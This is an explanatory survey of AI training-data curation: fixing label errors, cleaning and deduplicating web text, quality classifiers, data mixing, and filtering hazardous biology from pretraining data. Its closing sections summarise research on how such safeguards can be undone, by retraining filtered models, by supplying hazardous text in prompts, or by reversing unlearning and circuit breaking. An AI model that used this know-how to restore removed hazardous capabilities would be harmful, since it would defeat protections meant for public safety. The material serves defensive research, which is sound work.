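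Their models, which included GPT-4 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, are now old, and current ones probably make fewer careless mistakes. But a stronger model may still apply a different rule from the team's. If a company labels medical dosage questions from nurses as safe and the model classifies them as unsafe, it will flag hundreds of correct labels with high confidence. Writing down the criteria and including them in the prompt reduces this problem.

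The clearest advantage of using a language model to check labels is its low cost. Nahum and colleagues estimated that labelling with a language model was 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than paying people to do it. A team can therefore have a model check every label and have people review only the ones it flags.

### When people must review

Test data deserves human attention first because a wrong label, like a faulty test suite for a programming task, marks good answers as failures. After Nahum and colleagues corrected their test labels, GPT-4's score rose from 0.81 to 0.93 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. DeBERTa, a smaller model fine-tuned on uncorrected examples from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth among nine models. It may have ranked higher before partly because it had learned the same mistakes that the test contained.

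Banbury and colleagues paid about $7,100 to have people relabel about 70,000 validation and test images, with three labellers for each image, and then estimated an error rate of 2.2%. Doing the same for the six million training images would have cost around $600,000, so they used automatic methods for those. The winner of a later public competition reduced the error rate of the larger training set from 15.2% to 9.8% without relabelling it by hand.

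Many models tolerate some wrong labels in training. Goswami and colleagues found that most classifiers performed about as well when trained on uncleaned data as on data cleaned by one of the three better detectors. Wrong labels seem to harm small models more. When Banbury and colleagues raised the share of wrong labels in training from 6.8% to 15%, their smallest model lost 1.3% of accuracy and their largest lost 0.5%. They tested only image models, but the result is a reason to take some care over labels for the small classifiers that curators train to filter text.

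For training data, automatic correction is often good enough. Nahum and colleagues tried either deleting the flagged training examples or switching their labels. Both improved the trained model if the detector was very confident, and switching worked better because it kept the training set at full size. When examples were chosen at random, switching their labels did more damage than deleting them. An automatic rule therefore needs a strict confidence threshold, and someone should check a sample of its changes by hand. Where a missed error could do serious harm, as with prompts about weapons in a safety dataset, people should read every flagged item.

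Reviewers also need to read some items that no detector flagged, to estimate how many errors remain. Suppose the team with 1,000 prompts reads all 35 that confident learning flagged and finds 14 wrong labels. It then reads 300 of the other 965 at random and finds six more. At that rate, there are about 19 errors among the unflagged prompts and about 33 in the whole dataset, so the detector's precision was 40% and its recall about 42%. If the errors share a cause, such as an annotator who marked every mention of medicine as unsafe, the team can search for that pattern directly instead of relying on a classifier.

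Even a careful sample can underestimate the error rate and miss patterns in the labels. An earlier study by Larson and colleagues sampled 16,000 pages of RVL-CDIP and estimated that 8.1% of the training labels were wrong, leaving aside pages with several valid labels. The full review found 8.97%, a larger difference than chance would explain. The reviewers noticed some patterns only after reading thousands of pages. For example, some press releases were labelled "news article", but more were labelled "presentation".

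### Wrong labels and honest disagreement

An item can look mislabelled because two answers are defensible. Larson and Leach distinguished four outcomes. A label was "wrong" if another category clearly fitted better (3.84% of pages), "unknown" if no category fitted (5.17%), and "mixed" if several did (1.49%). The reviewers marked a further 1% as "unsure" and did not count them as errors. Relabelling fixes only the wrong labels. A page that fits no category has to be removed or given a new category, and a mixed page needs a format that allows more than one label.

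An error rate also depends on the criteria used to judge the labels. The creators of RVL-CDIP never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own after reading the first 16,000 pages, and revised them during the full review. For example, they found scanned cheques under both "budget" and "invoice", and assigned them all to "budget" because cheques were more common there. This made every cheque labelled "invoice" an error. Assigning them all to "invoice" would also have been reasonable, so some of the 10.5% reflects choices like this one. Larson and Leach also say that the boundary between letters and memos, the source of many errors, is often unclear.

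Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The crowd workers Nahum and colleagues hired agreed with each other 60.5% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, so their kappa was only 0.07. The annotators of RVL-CDIP reached a kappa of 0.74 on a sample from five categories.

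Low agreement can mean that the annotators were careless or that the question was hard, and asking them to discuss their differences helps show which. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, the two experts' kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after discussion. Most of their differences therefore came from something that talking could resolve, such as an overlooked detail. They still disagreed on about 7% of the examples, where calling either answer an error would be arbitrary.

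When an item is ambiguous, a team can keep every annotator's vote and train on the proportions, or exclude the item from tests. Goswami and colleagues note that individual votes can identify ambiguous items but published datasets seldom include them, so it is worth saving them from the start. Saving votes matters even more for preference labels, because people can reasonably prefer different answers. In a safety dataset, persistent disagreement usually means that the policy is unclear. If half the annotators consider a question about lock-picking unsafe, somebody has to decide what the assistant should do and write it down before anyone relabels the prompts.

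### Tools and their status in 2026

Cleanlab is the main open-source package for confident learning. It takes the labels and the out-of-sample probabilities, and returns a list of suspect items with a quality score for each label. Larson and Leach used version 2.9.0 for their audit. In January 2026, Handshake, a recruitment platform that also sells training data to AI developers, bought the company behind Cleanlab. Northcutt (2026), in *Letter from the CEO*, told users that the team would now concentrate on producing data for frontier models. Temkin (2026), in *AI data labeler Handshake buys Cleanlab, an acquisition target of multiple others*, reported that Handshake mainly wanted the staff. The package will stay available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to PrivSource's *Handshake Acquires Cleanlab* (2026), an entry in a database of company deals. Users can keep running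 it but may not get new features.

Argilla is an open-source tool that lets engineers and subject experts review examples together. A team loads text, optionally with labels suggested by a model, and gets back the reviewers' answers. Argilla became part of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, in 2024. Its developers have stopped adding features but still promise to fix bugs, and are looking for someone to take over the project.

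Label Studio, from HumanSignal, does similar work for text, images and audio. It suits teams that need a custom form, such as one with separate fields for "wrong", "mixed" and "unsure". Lilac was built for inspection rather than labelling, and it groups a text dataset by meaning so that the curator can search and read each group. Databricks bought Lilac's developer in 2024, so a new user should check when the code last changed before relying on it.

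A short script can replace much of Lilac for a first pass. It computes an embedding for each item, groups the items, and prints each group's size with ten random members. An annotation tool is harder to replace because it may hold the only record of who gave each label and when. Teams can guard against losing that record by exporting every vote to a plain file, with the item's identifier and the version of the criteria the annotator used.

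## Cleaning, deduplicating and scoring web text

Pretraining text has no labels to correct, so curating it mainly means deciding which pages to keep. Most of the pages come from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web and lets anyone download the result. The pipeline behind Dolma 3, the pretraining collection for Olmo 3, is a useful example because Ettinger and colleagues published how many documents each step removed. The table gives these losses as shares of the original 252.6 billion documents.

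| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked web addresses (spam, adult sites) | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Too short or too long | 40.4% | 58.7% |
| Too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% | 36.6% |
| Repetition within the page | 12.5% | 24.1% |
| Nothing left after deleting boilerplate lines | 2.8% | 21.3% |
| Not English | 2.4% | 18.8% |
| Too many suspicious sentences | 3.7% | 15.2% |
| Exact copies | 10.3% | 5.1% |
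| Near copies | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Repeated passages | Under 0.1% (but 14% of the remaining text) | 3.8% |

These figures depend on the order of the steps. More than half of Common Crawl is in languages other than English, yet the language filter removed only 2.4% of the pool, presumably because earlier rules had already discarded most of the non-English pages. The rules give the same result in any order, but running the slow ones on as few pages as possible saves money. Ai2 spent about $11,300 on rented servers for the steps before deduplication, and the check for internal repetition took almost a third of the time.

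### From web page to plain text

Common Crawl supplies raw web pages and plain text already extracted from them. The plain text still contains menus and other boilerplate, so careful teams extract it again from the raw pages. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, reports using a program called trafilatura for this, and Ai2 used another called Resiliparse. Many extractors damage equations and program code, so the AI company Reflection wrote its own, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

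Extracting text from PDFs requires a model that reads an image of each page. These models sometimes repeat the same text over and over, especially on blank or unclear pages. Reflection built a detector that found 92% of these loops, with a precision of 89.5%.

A small classifier then identifies the language. Ai2 kept a page if the classifier gave English a probability of at least 0.65. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a threshold of 0.5 for a dataset built at the Chinese company Meituan. *CORTEX* (2026) describes saving compute by discarding the obvious cases with a fast filter before a better classifier checks the rest. A strict threshold can exclude pages that use a regional dialect or mix two languages, even if a person could easily read them.

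### Rules that delete good pages

Many pipelines still use rules that DeepMind wrote in 2021 for its Gopher model. The rules are fast because they use surface features such as word count and the proportion of symbols. However, their thresholds suit ordinary prose, so a page of mathematics can fail for containing too many symbols.

Li and colleagues dropped five standard rules and loosened three. For example, they lowered the minimum share of letters from 0.8 to 0.26 and the minimum page length from 50 words to 25. They exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from all the rules. The new rules kept 87.3% of 39.1 billion documents, while the original rules would have kept 32.6%. Li and colleagues take this as proof that the old rules discard too much useful text. The gap alone can't prove that, since a later quality model rejected almost a third of the documents that the new rules kept.

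Reflection has more direct evidence. It sorted its pages by subject before filtering them, then applied the standard rules to the technical text it had kept. The rules would have deleted 80% to 88% of the tokens in each technical subject, about 1.8 trillion in all. These deletions would be mistakes only if Reflection had judged quality well, but losses that large are a good reason to test the rules on each subject separately.

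To choose rules for each subject, Reflection had a language model score a few thousand pages from 0 to 4, then measured the efficiency of each candidate rule:

e = (mean score of the text kept − mean score of all the text) / share of tokens removed.

Suppose the mean score is 1.5. A rule that removes 10% of the tokens and raises the mean to 1.6 has an efficiency of 1.0. One that removes 30% and raises it to 1.7 has an efficiency of 0.67, so it discards more text for each unit of improvement. Deleting pages at random has an expected efficiency of zero. Before Reflection adopted any leading rule, someone there read examples of what it would delete. After the whole process, including deduplication, about 35% of the mathematical text and less than 7% of the general English text remained.

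### Finding near copies with MinHash

Software can easily find identical pages by computing a hash of each document, a number that depends on the whole text. It then keeps one document for each hash. But changing a single comma changes the hash completely, so finding near copies requires another method, usually MinHash.

MinHash treats a document as a set of overlapping word sequences, or n-grams, usually five words long. "The parcel arrived two days late" contains two, "the parcel arrived two days" and "parcel arrived two days late". The Jaccard similarity s of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either.

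A 204-word page has 200 five-word sequences if none repeats. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 195 of 205 distinct sequences, and their similarity s is 0.95. With ten scattered changes, they share 150 of 250, and s drops to 0.6.

Comparing every pair of documents directly would take too long. After Ai2 had removed exact copies, the remaining 12.8 billion documents formed about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. Comparing them all at a million pairs a second would take more than two million years.

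MinHash replaces each document with a short signature. A hash function gives every sequence an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the smallest number in each document. Among all the sequences that appear in either of two documents, each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The documents keep the same number if they share that sequence and different numbers if they don't, so the chance that they agree is s, the fraction of these sequences that appear in both. Repeating this with 112 different hash functions gives each document a signature of 112 numbers.

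The software then splits the numbers into b bands of r numbers each. Two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on every number in at least one band. The chance of agreeing throughout a given band is s^r, so the chance of failing in every band is (1 − s^r)^b, and the chance of a match is

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

Sorting the documents by each band brings the matches together without comparing every pair.

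*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Hugging Face's report on a large open web collection, used 14 bands of 8 hashes to target pairs of documents at least 75% similar. *MoganBert-TR* reports the same setting two years later. Ai2 chose 26 bands of 11 for Dolma 3, to target 80% similarity.

| Similarity | Chance of a match, 14 bands of 8 | Chance of a match, 26 bands of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1% |
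| 0.6 | 21% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 41% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 90% |
| 0.9 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

More numbers per band make a match less likely, while more bands give each pair more chances to match. The page with ten changed words would usually survive either setting. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports using far more hashes (9,000 per document) after lighter settings produced worse models. It describes them as 20 buckets (bands) of 450. By the formula, that would miss most pairs even at 99% similarity, so the two numbers are probably swapped.

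A MinHash match only suggests that two documents are copies, so Ai2 linked matching documents into groups and calculated the real similarity of every pair in groups of fewer than 500 documents. It used a stricter MinHash setting for larger groups. It kept one document from each set of confirmed copies, the one Common Crawl had collected most recently.

Memory was also a limit, so Ai2 divided the documents into 32 parts and looked for near copies only within each part. If the division was random, two near copies had a one in 32 chance of landing in the same part. A page with thousands of near copies would be reduced to about 32 copies, but both copies in an isolated pair would usually survive. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that its version of RefinedWeb had gone through MinHash in 16 parts, and that a single search over the whole dataset would have removed a further 45% of the documents.

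### When deduplication goes too far

When Hugging Face built FineWeb, it found that removing near copies within each crawl worked better than removing them across all crawls. After removing near copies across all crawls, it trained one model on the pages that remained from a 2013 crawl and another on the pages removed from that crawl. The model trained on the removed pages performed better. The remaining pages contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text. Good pages tend to stay online and appear in many crawls, so the process had probably deleted most of them as copies by the time it reached its last crawl. Removing copies only within each crawl left 20 trillion tokens.

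The number of copies is therefore a weak sign of quality, and some developers use it. They keep one copy of each document, record how many there were, and repeat the frequently copied ones in training. *K2-V2* (2025) gives a document with two to five copies a weight of 3, and one with more than a thousand a weight of 10. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to many languages, calls this "rehydration" and reports that it helped even in languages where deduplication had brought little improvement. Ai2 instead discarded the copy counts and later used a classifier to choose which pages to repeat.

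Semantic deduplication goes further than MinHash by using embeddings to compare the meanings of documents. Li and colleagues used it to find pages built on a template, such as tax calculators that differ only in the place and the rate. It reduced their collection from 7.97 billion documents to 6.42 billion. However, it can mistake two specialist articles on one subject for duplicates because they share vocabulary. Even among pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more, 37.5% were false matches, rising to 85% among pairs between 0.90 and 0.92.

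To reduce these errors, Li and colleagues required more than one match before deleting a document. Each similar neighbour adds at most 8 points to the document's score, and the software deletes it only when the total passes 10. This lowered the rate of false matches in the closest group, but only to 28%. Their test models did worse without semantic deduplication, so it seems to have helped on balance, but each mistaken deletion matters more in a small specialist collection.

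### Training a quality classifier

The remaining pages are mostly readable and distinct, but many are of little use. To rank them, Ai2 trained a classifier with fastText, a program that represents a page by averaging the vectors of its words and short phrases. The classifier is much less accurate than a language model, but it uses so little compute that it can run on billions of pages.

The classifier learned to tell examples of good text from 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text. The good examples came from two collections of chatbot conversations (UltraChat and WildChat), a set of mostly synthetic instructions and answers (OpenHermes 2.5), and a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A page's score therefore measures how closely the page resembles helpful answers and explanations. A confident but wrong explanation can score higher than an accurate table of measurements.

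This recipe follows *DataComp-LM*, which was designed to isolate the effect of training data. Participants select data from the same 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and use the same procedure to train models of 412 million to 7 billion parameters, which are then evaluated on 53 tests. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the organisers' own dataset, which relied on a fastText filter, scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

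Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu, released in the same year, by filtering web pages for educational value. It had Llama 3 score more than 400,000 pages from 0 to 5, trained a small classifier to predict those scores, and kept the pages that the classifier scored 3 or higher. This reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. In Hugging Face's own test, a small model trained on the filtered text scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for a model trained on the unfiltered text.

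FineWeb-Edu has done less well in recent comparisons. Li and colleagues trained identical models with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens from each of five datasets. OpenBookQA, in the last column, tests elementary science.

| Dataset | Average of ten tests | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuraWeb | 48.1 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| DataComp-LM baseline | 46.3 | 39.2 | 41.8 |
| Nemotron-CC | 45.7 | 36.3 | 40.3 |
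| Dolma 3 | 45.3 | 40.6 | 40.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 44.3 | 28.0 | 44.2 |

FineWeb-Edu came first on OpenBookQA but scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. Small models' MMLU scores depend heavily on how the tester poses the questions, so these results are hard to compare with Hugging Face's. Li and colleagues, who ran the comparison, also built the winning dataset, CuraWeb. Still, its lead over the DataComp-LM baseline held when they extended both runs to a trillion tokens.

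Reflection tested the classifiers directly on a deliberately difficult set of good and bad pages, including well-written documents on taboo subjects. It measured how often each classifier gave a good page a higher score than a bad one, where chance is 50%. The DataComp-LM classifier scored 65%, FineWeb-Edu's 52% and Reflection's own 91%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which measures educational value. Reflection also chose both the pages and the definition of quality.

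The training experiments are more convincing. A model trained on pages ranked by the DataComp-LM classifier would have needed about 1.35 times as much compute to predict general web text as well as one trained on pages ranked by Reflection's classifier. Reflection's classifier learned from several hundred thousand pages labelled by a strong language model, with extra examples of rare formats. These better training examples seem to account for part of the gain, since a fastText classifier trained on the same labels also beat both older classifiers on every agreement test.

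### Mixing the sources

Developers also have to decide how much of the training text should be about science, sport or politics, which quality scores don't determine. Ai2 chose its proportions by training many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, with about five models for every source or topic. It then fitted a formula that predicts each test result from the proportions, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average result.

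The chosen mixture contained much more science, mathematics and software than the web does. Ai2 measured the effect in bits per byte, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the average improved by 0.056, although results got worse on 13 of the 54 tasks.

The choice of data mixture also depends on the tests used to compare candidates. When Ai2 optimised the mixture for mathematics, the maths score improved from 0.719 to 0.586 (lower is better). Optimising for code instead gave a maths score of 0.619. A team should therefore decide what the model is for before searching for the best proportions.

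### Strict filtering and repetition

The best amount of filtering depends on how long the model will train. Suppose a team has 8 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth, or 0.8 trillion. A trial run of 100 billion tokens never repeats a page. The real run, at 6 trillion tokens, goes through the filtered text seven and a half times, and the model learns less from each further pass. The trial will therefore make strict filtering look better than it is for the real run.

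Reflection corrects for this by shrinking the supply of text along with the run. The trial in this example is a sixtieth as long as the real run, so it would get a sixtieth of the filtered text, about 13 billion tokens, and would also make seven and a half passes over it. With this correction, Reflection divided its English web text into 20 quality tiers and tested how many to keep. Keeping the top three worked best in the smallest trials, and keeping the top six worked best in the largest. The final run was much longer than any of these trials, so Reflection extrapolated and kept the top nine tiers, or 45% of the text. It did not test that choice at full size.

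Some evidence also supports strict filtering. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues found that training for up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset can work better than a single pass over a dataset ten times larger. This held at several compute budgets, but only after they adjusted the training recipe to suit repeated data.

Pages need not all be repeated equally often. Ai2 discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages in each topic and repeats the rest according to score, up to seven times for the best. It compared this scheme with simple cut-offs by training 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with the amount of repetition set to imitate a run of 4.51 trillion tokens. The models' scores are again in bits per byte.

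| Text used | Average passes | Questions and answers | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.1 | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30% | 1.8 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Top 10% | 5.6 | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5% | 11.1 | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Graded repetition | Varies by page | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

Graded repetition did best in every column. On maths and code, its lead over the best cut-off was larger than the gap between the best and worst cut-offs, so for those subjects the choice of cut-off may matter less than switching to graded repetition. Reflection also found a smaller benefit. Its schedule, which repeats the best pages about twice, was roughly 10% more compute-efficient than treating all the retained pages alike. A team that still lacks enough good text can have a model rewrite its poorer pages, but this creates other problems.

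### Subjects, dialects and languages

A filter that favours one kind of writing changes which subjects a model learns about. Li and colleagues sorted 50 million documents from FineWeb-Edu and 50 million from CuraWeb by subject. The three largest subjects made up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu but 26.5% of CuraWeb, and FineWeb-Edu had less on subjects such as law, business and entertainment. That shortage might matter more for a customer-support assistant than for a maths tutor.

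Ai2 sorts pages into 24 topics before ranking them, and compares each page only with others on the same topic. This way, the classifier that ranks them can't remove a whole subject just because its pages don't look like explanations. The safeguard depends on correct sorting, and Ai2's topic classifier agrees with the reference labels about 76% of the time.

Sorting text by topic doesn't help people who write about the same subject in a different dialect. C4, an older Google dataset, excluded any page containing a word from a blocklist. Jesse Dodge and colleagues found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that this disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, including text in African American English. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues ran a copy of GPT-3's quality filter on articles from American school newspapers. Articles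 from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass.

Both studies concern older filters, and a newer classifier might do better or worse. A curator can check by collecting a few hundred acceptable pages in each dialect that matters to the project and comparing the share that passes. If the rates differ widely, the curator can add pages in the neglected dialect to the classifier's good examples or set a separate threshold for that dialect.

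Other languages also need their own rules. A limit on average word length that suits English will penalise Turkish, which builds long words out of suffixes. *MoganBert-TR* took the Turkish part of FineWeb2, which had already gone through one pipeline, and applied a quality filter made for Turkish. For German, *Aleph-Alpha-GermanWeb* (Burns, Parcalabescu and colleagues, 2026) beat FineWeb2 with a combination of rules, classifiers and synthetic text. With a model of 8 billion parameters, it even beat FineWeb2 plus Wikipedia and other carefully chosen sources. The dataset changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

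### Toolkits

Four open-source toolkits cover most of this work. Each reads a collection of documents and writes out a smaller one, usually with scores attached, but they suit different machines.

| Toolkit | Developer | Hardware and scale | Main steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTrove | Hugging Face | Ordinary processors, from one computer to a large cluster; it produced FineWeb | Extraction, language, rules, exact and MinHash deduplication, tokenising |
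| NeMo Curator | NVIDIA | NVIDIA GPUs for the heavy steps, on one or many machines | The same, plus semantic deduplication and ready-made quality classifiers |
| Dolma toolkit | Ai2 | One large machine with many processors; it produced the 3-trillion-token original Dolma | Tagging, exact deduplication, mixing, tokenising |
| Data-Juicer | Alibaba | One computer or a cluster, with GPUs for some steps | Over a hundred separate operations for text, images, audio and video |

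DataTrove is a sensible default for a team that wants to follow FineWeb's steps and has no GPUs to spare. NeMo Curator suits a team that already rents NVIDIA hardware better, particularly if the team wants to compare embeddings or run a neural classifier over every page. Data-Juicer is convenient for smaller, more varied collections, including fine-tuning sets.

The Dolma toolkit is harder to recommend for new work because it can't find near copies with MinHash, and Ai2 built newer programs for Olmo 3. Duplodocus removes exact and near copies across many machines, and datamap-rs handles the filtering. Both are open source, so a team can reproduce much of the Dolma 3 pipeline. With any of these tools, it helps to process a small part of a crawl first and read a few hundred of the pages that each step deletes, because this will reveal a threshold that is wrong for the collection long before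 its effects appear in a trained model.

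## Removing unwanted content from pretraining data

Quality filters discard pages that would teach a model very little, but a developer may also want to remove informative pages whose content the model shouldn't learn, such as clear and accurate papers on hazardous biology. It makes sense to do this before training because knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. "Unlearning" methods, which adjust a trained model so that it seems to forget a subject, tend only to hide the knowledge, and a little further training often brings it back.

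*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one such removal from start to finish. The researchers worked at EleutherAI (a research group that releases open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain.

### Building the filter

The first step is to define what to remove. "Dangerous biology" is too vague, because the same paper can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues took their definition from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is close to hazardous subjects but harmless in itself. This let them study filtering safely, but it also let them skip the hardest part. A developer filtering out a real hazard has to decide which kinds of document to remove and write down the rule.

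The next step is to build a labelled sample. The team had 24,453 papers on the target subject and 66,360 on general biology. The general papers matter because a classifier trained to tell target papers only from random web pages might learn to detect biology as a whole. Almost all of these examples were scientific papers, which are unlike most web text, so the team had one language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and another label about 75,000 web pages.

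A filter then kept every document that contained fewer than two terms from a list of 6,178, which was 91.58% of the pretraining documents. To make the list, a language model picked out technical terms from the target papers, and the team removed those that were too common in general biology. The filter runs quickly on ordinary processors because it only looks up words.

In the two-stage version of the filter, a classifier estimates the probability that each document in the remaining 8.42% is harmful. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little, so they set the threshold at 0.0105 and kept a document only if its estimated probability of being harmless was about 99% or higher. This removed 4.96% of the midtraining documents, compared with 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5.

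The last step is to train two models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, and compare them. A good classifier score can't replace this step, as an experiment at Anthropic shows. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a set of written rules did best on synthetic test documents, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.96, against 0.94 for a much smaller fine-tuned model. But a model trained on text filtered by a two-step combination of these classifiers did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked well. The test scores probably didn't predict these results because real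 web pages differ from the synthetic documents.

The final comparison also needs a trustworthy test. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options together, and the software compares the probability the model assigns to each one.

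### Why rare targets are hard

Suppose a collection has a billion documents and 0.1% of them are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Removed | 950,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Kept | 50,000 | 989,010,000 |

The filter's precision is less than 9%, so about 11 of every 12 documents it removes are harmless. The loss is only 1% of the collection, but the mistakes will be concentrated in documents that resemble the unwanted ones. If the collection has 20 million harmless documents on biology and medicine, and the filter wrongly removes 8 million of them, the model loses 40% of the harmless documents on those subjects.

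A second classifier can recover much of this text. Suppose it checks the 10.94 million flagged documents and again flags 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The filter then removes only about 500,000 harmless documents, and its precision rises to 64%. However, it misses 97,500 harmful documents, nearly twice as many as before. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because two classifiers trained on similar examples tend to make the same mistakes.

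Precision measured on a test set can also greatly overstate precision on web text. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list had 98% recall and 44% precision on test documents, but more than a third of those documents contained the targeted content. On the pretraining text, the list flagged 8.42% of documents, while the full two-stage filter with a threshold of 0.5 removed only 0.94%. If the classifier was roughly accurate at that threshold, the keyword list's precision on the pretraining text was around 11%.

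### Results at 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion for midtraining. Models trained on filtered data went through their smaller datasets slightly more than once so that every model saw the same amount of text. The table shows four of the combinations they tried. Random guessing would score 25% on either version of the hazard test.

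| Filter | Hazard test, options shown | Hazard test, options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords only, with the classifier added for midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

After filtering, the models scored at about chance on the harder version of the test, but above chance on the ordinary one. They may have kept some of the knowledge, or learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

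O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss of unrelated ability, although filtering with the keyword list alone lowered the general average by about half a point. The higher averages in the last two rows come almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model. All these models were modest by the standards of 2025, and four general tests might not detect a loss in a narrow scientific field.

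The most compute-intensive version of the filter, including training the classifier, used 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training the model. Its share of GPU time was probably larger. The filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. At the speed assumed in the earlier budget for a cleaning project, training would take about 22,000 GPU-hours, so filtering could take roughly a tenth as much GPU time as training.

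The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 further steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the target subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not change what the filtered models knew about the target subject.

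Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. A model with a search tool could therefore make up for much of what the filter removed. Adding circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defences worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

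The team also tried to misinform the model, rather than just leave it ignorant, by adding papers rewritten to contain false information. This often raised the model's scores on the hazard test. The team suspects that the false papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Filtering individual tokens

A long document may be harmless apart from one paragraph. Deleting the whole document wastes the rest, but a model can learn from that paragraph if it stays. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in its English training documents.

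In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered tokens instead of documents. They tried to remove medicine, a safe stand-in for a hazardous subject, while keeping the rest of biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

To label tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. About 600 features concerned medicine, and a token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then added neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, to capture the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Labelling the full collection this way would have taken too much computation, so they trained a small classifier to imitate the labels.

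The paper tested two ways of using the labels. The first lets the model read medical tokens but excludes them from the training loss, so the model is not trained to predict them. The second also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, and it worked better. The largest model trained with the second method predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

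These ratios exaggerate the practical difference, because both methods brought scores on two medical exams close to chance. Token filtering has a clearer advantage in preserving ability in biology. When Rathi and Radford varied the thresholds on models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced that ability less for the same loss of medical ability.

Token filtering still depends on good labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A lower threshold can compensate for a poor classifier by removing nearly everything on the subject and a lot of harmless text. They found that this loss harmed larger models less, but strict filtering lowered performance on everything.

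### What it costs to undo a filter

Resistance to 10,000 steps of retraining is impressive compared with earlier methods, but those steps are cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a full retraining run like O'Brien and colleagues' costs about $50. Suitable text is harder to get. The questions for the WMDP tests and the accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to create, and text with real hazardous detail could be even harder to collect.

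Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as other language models learn from text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Viral protein sequences are easy to get from public databases.

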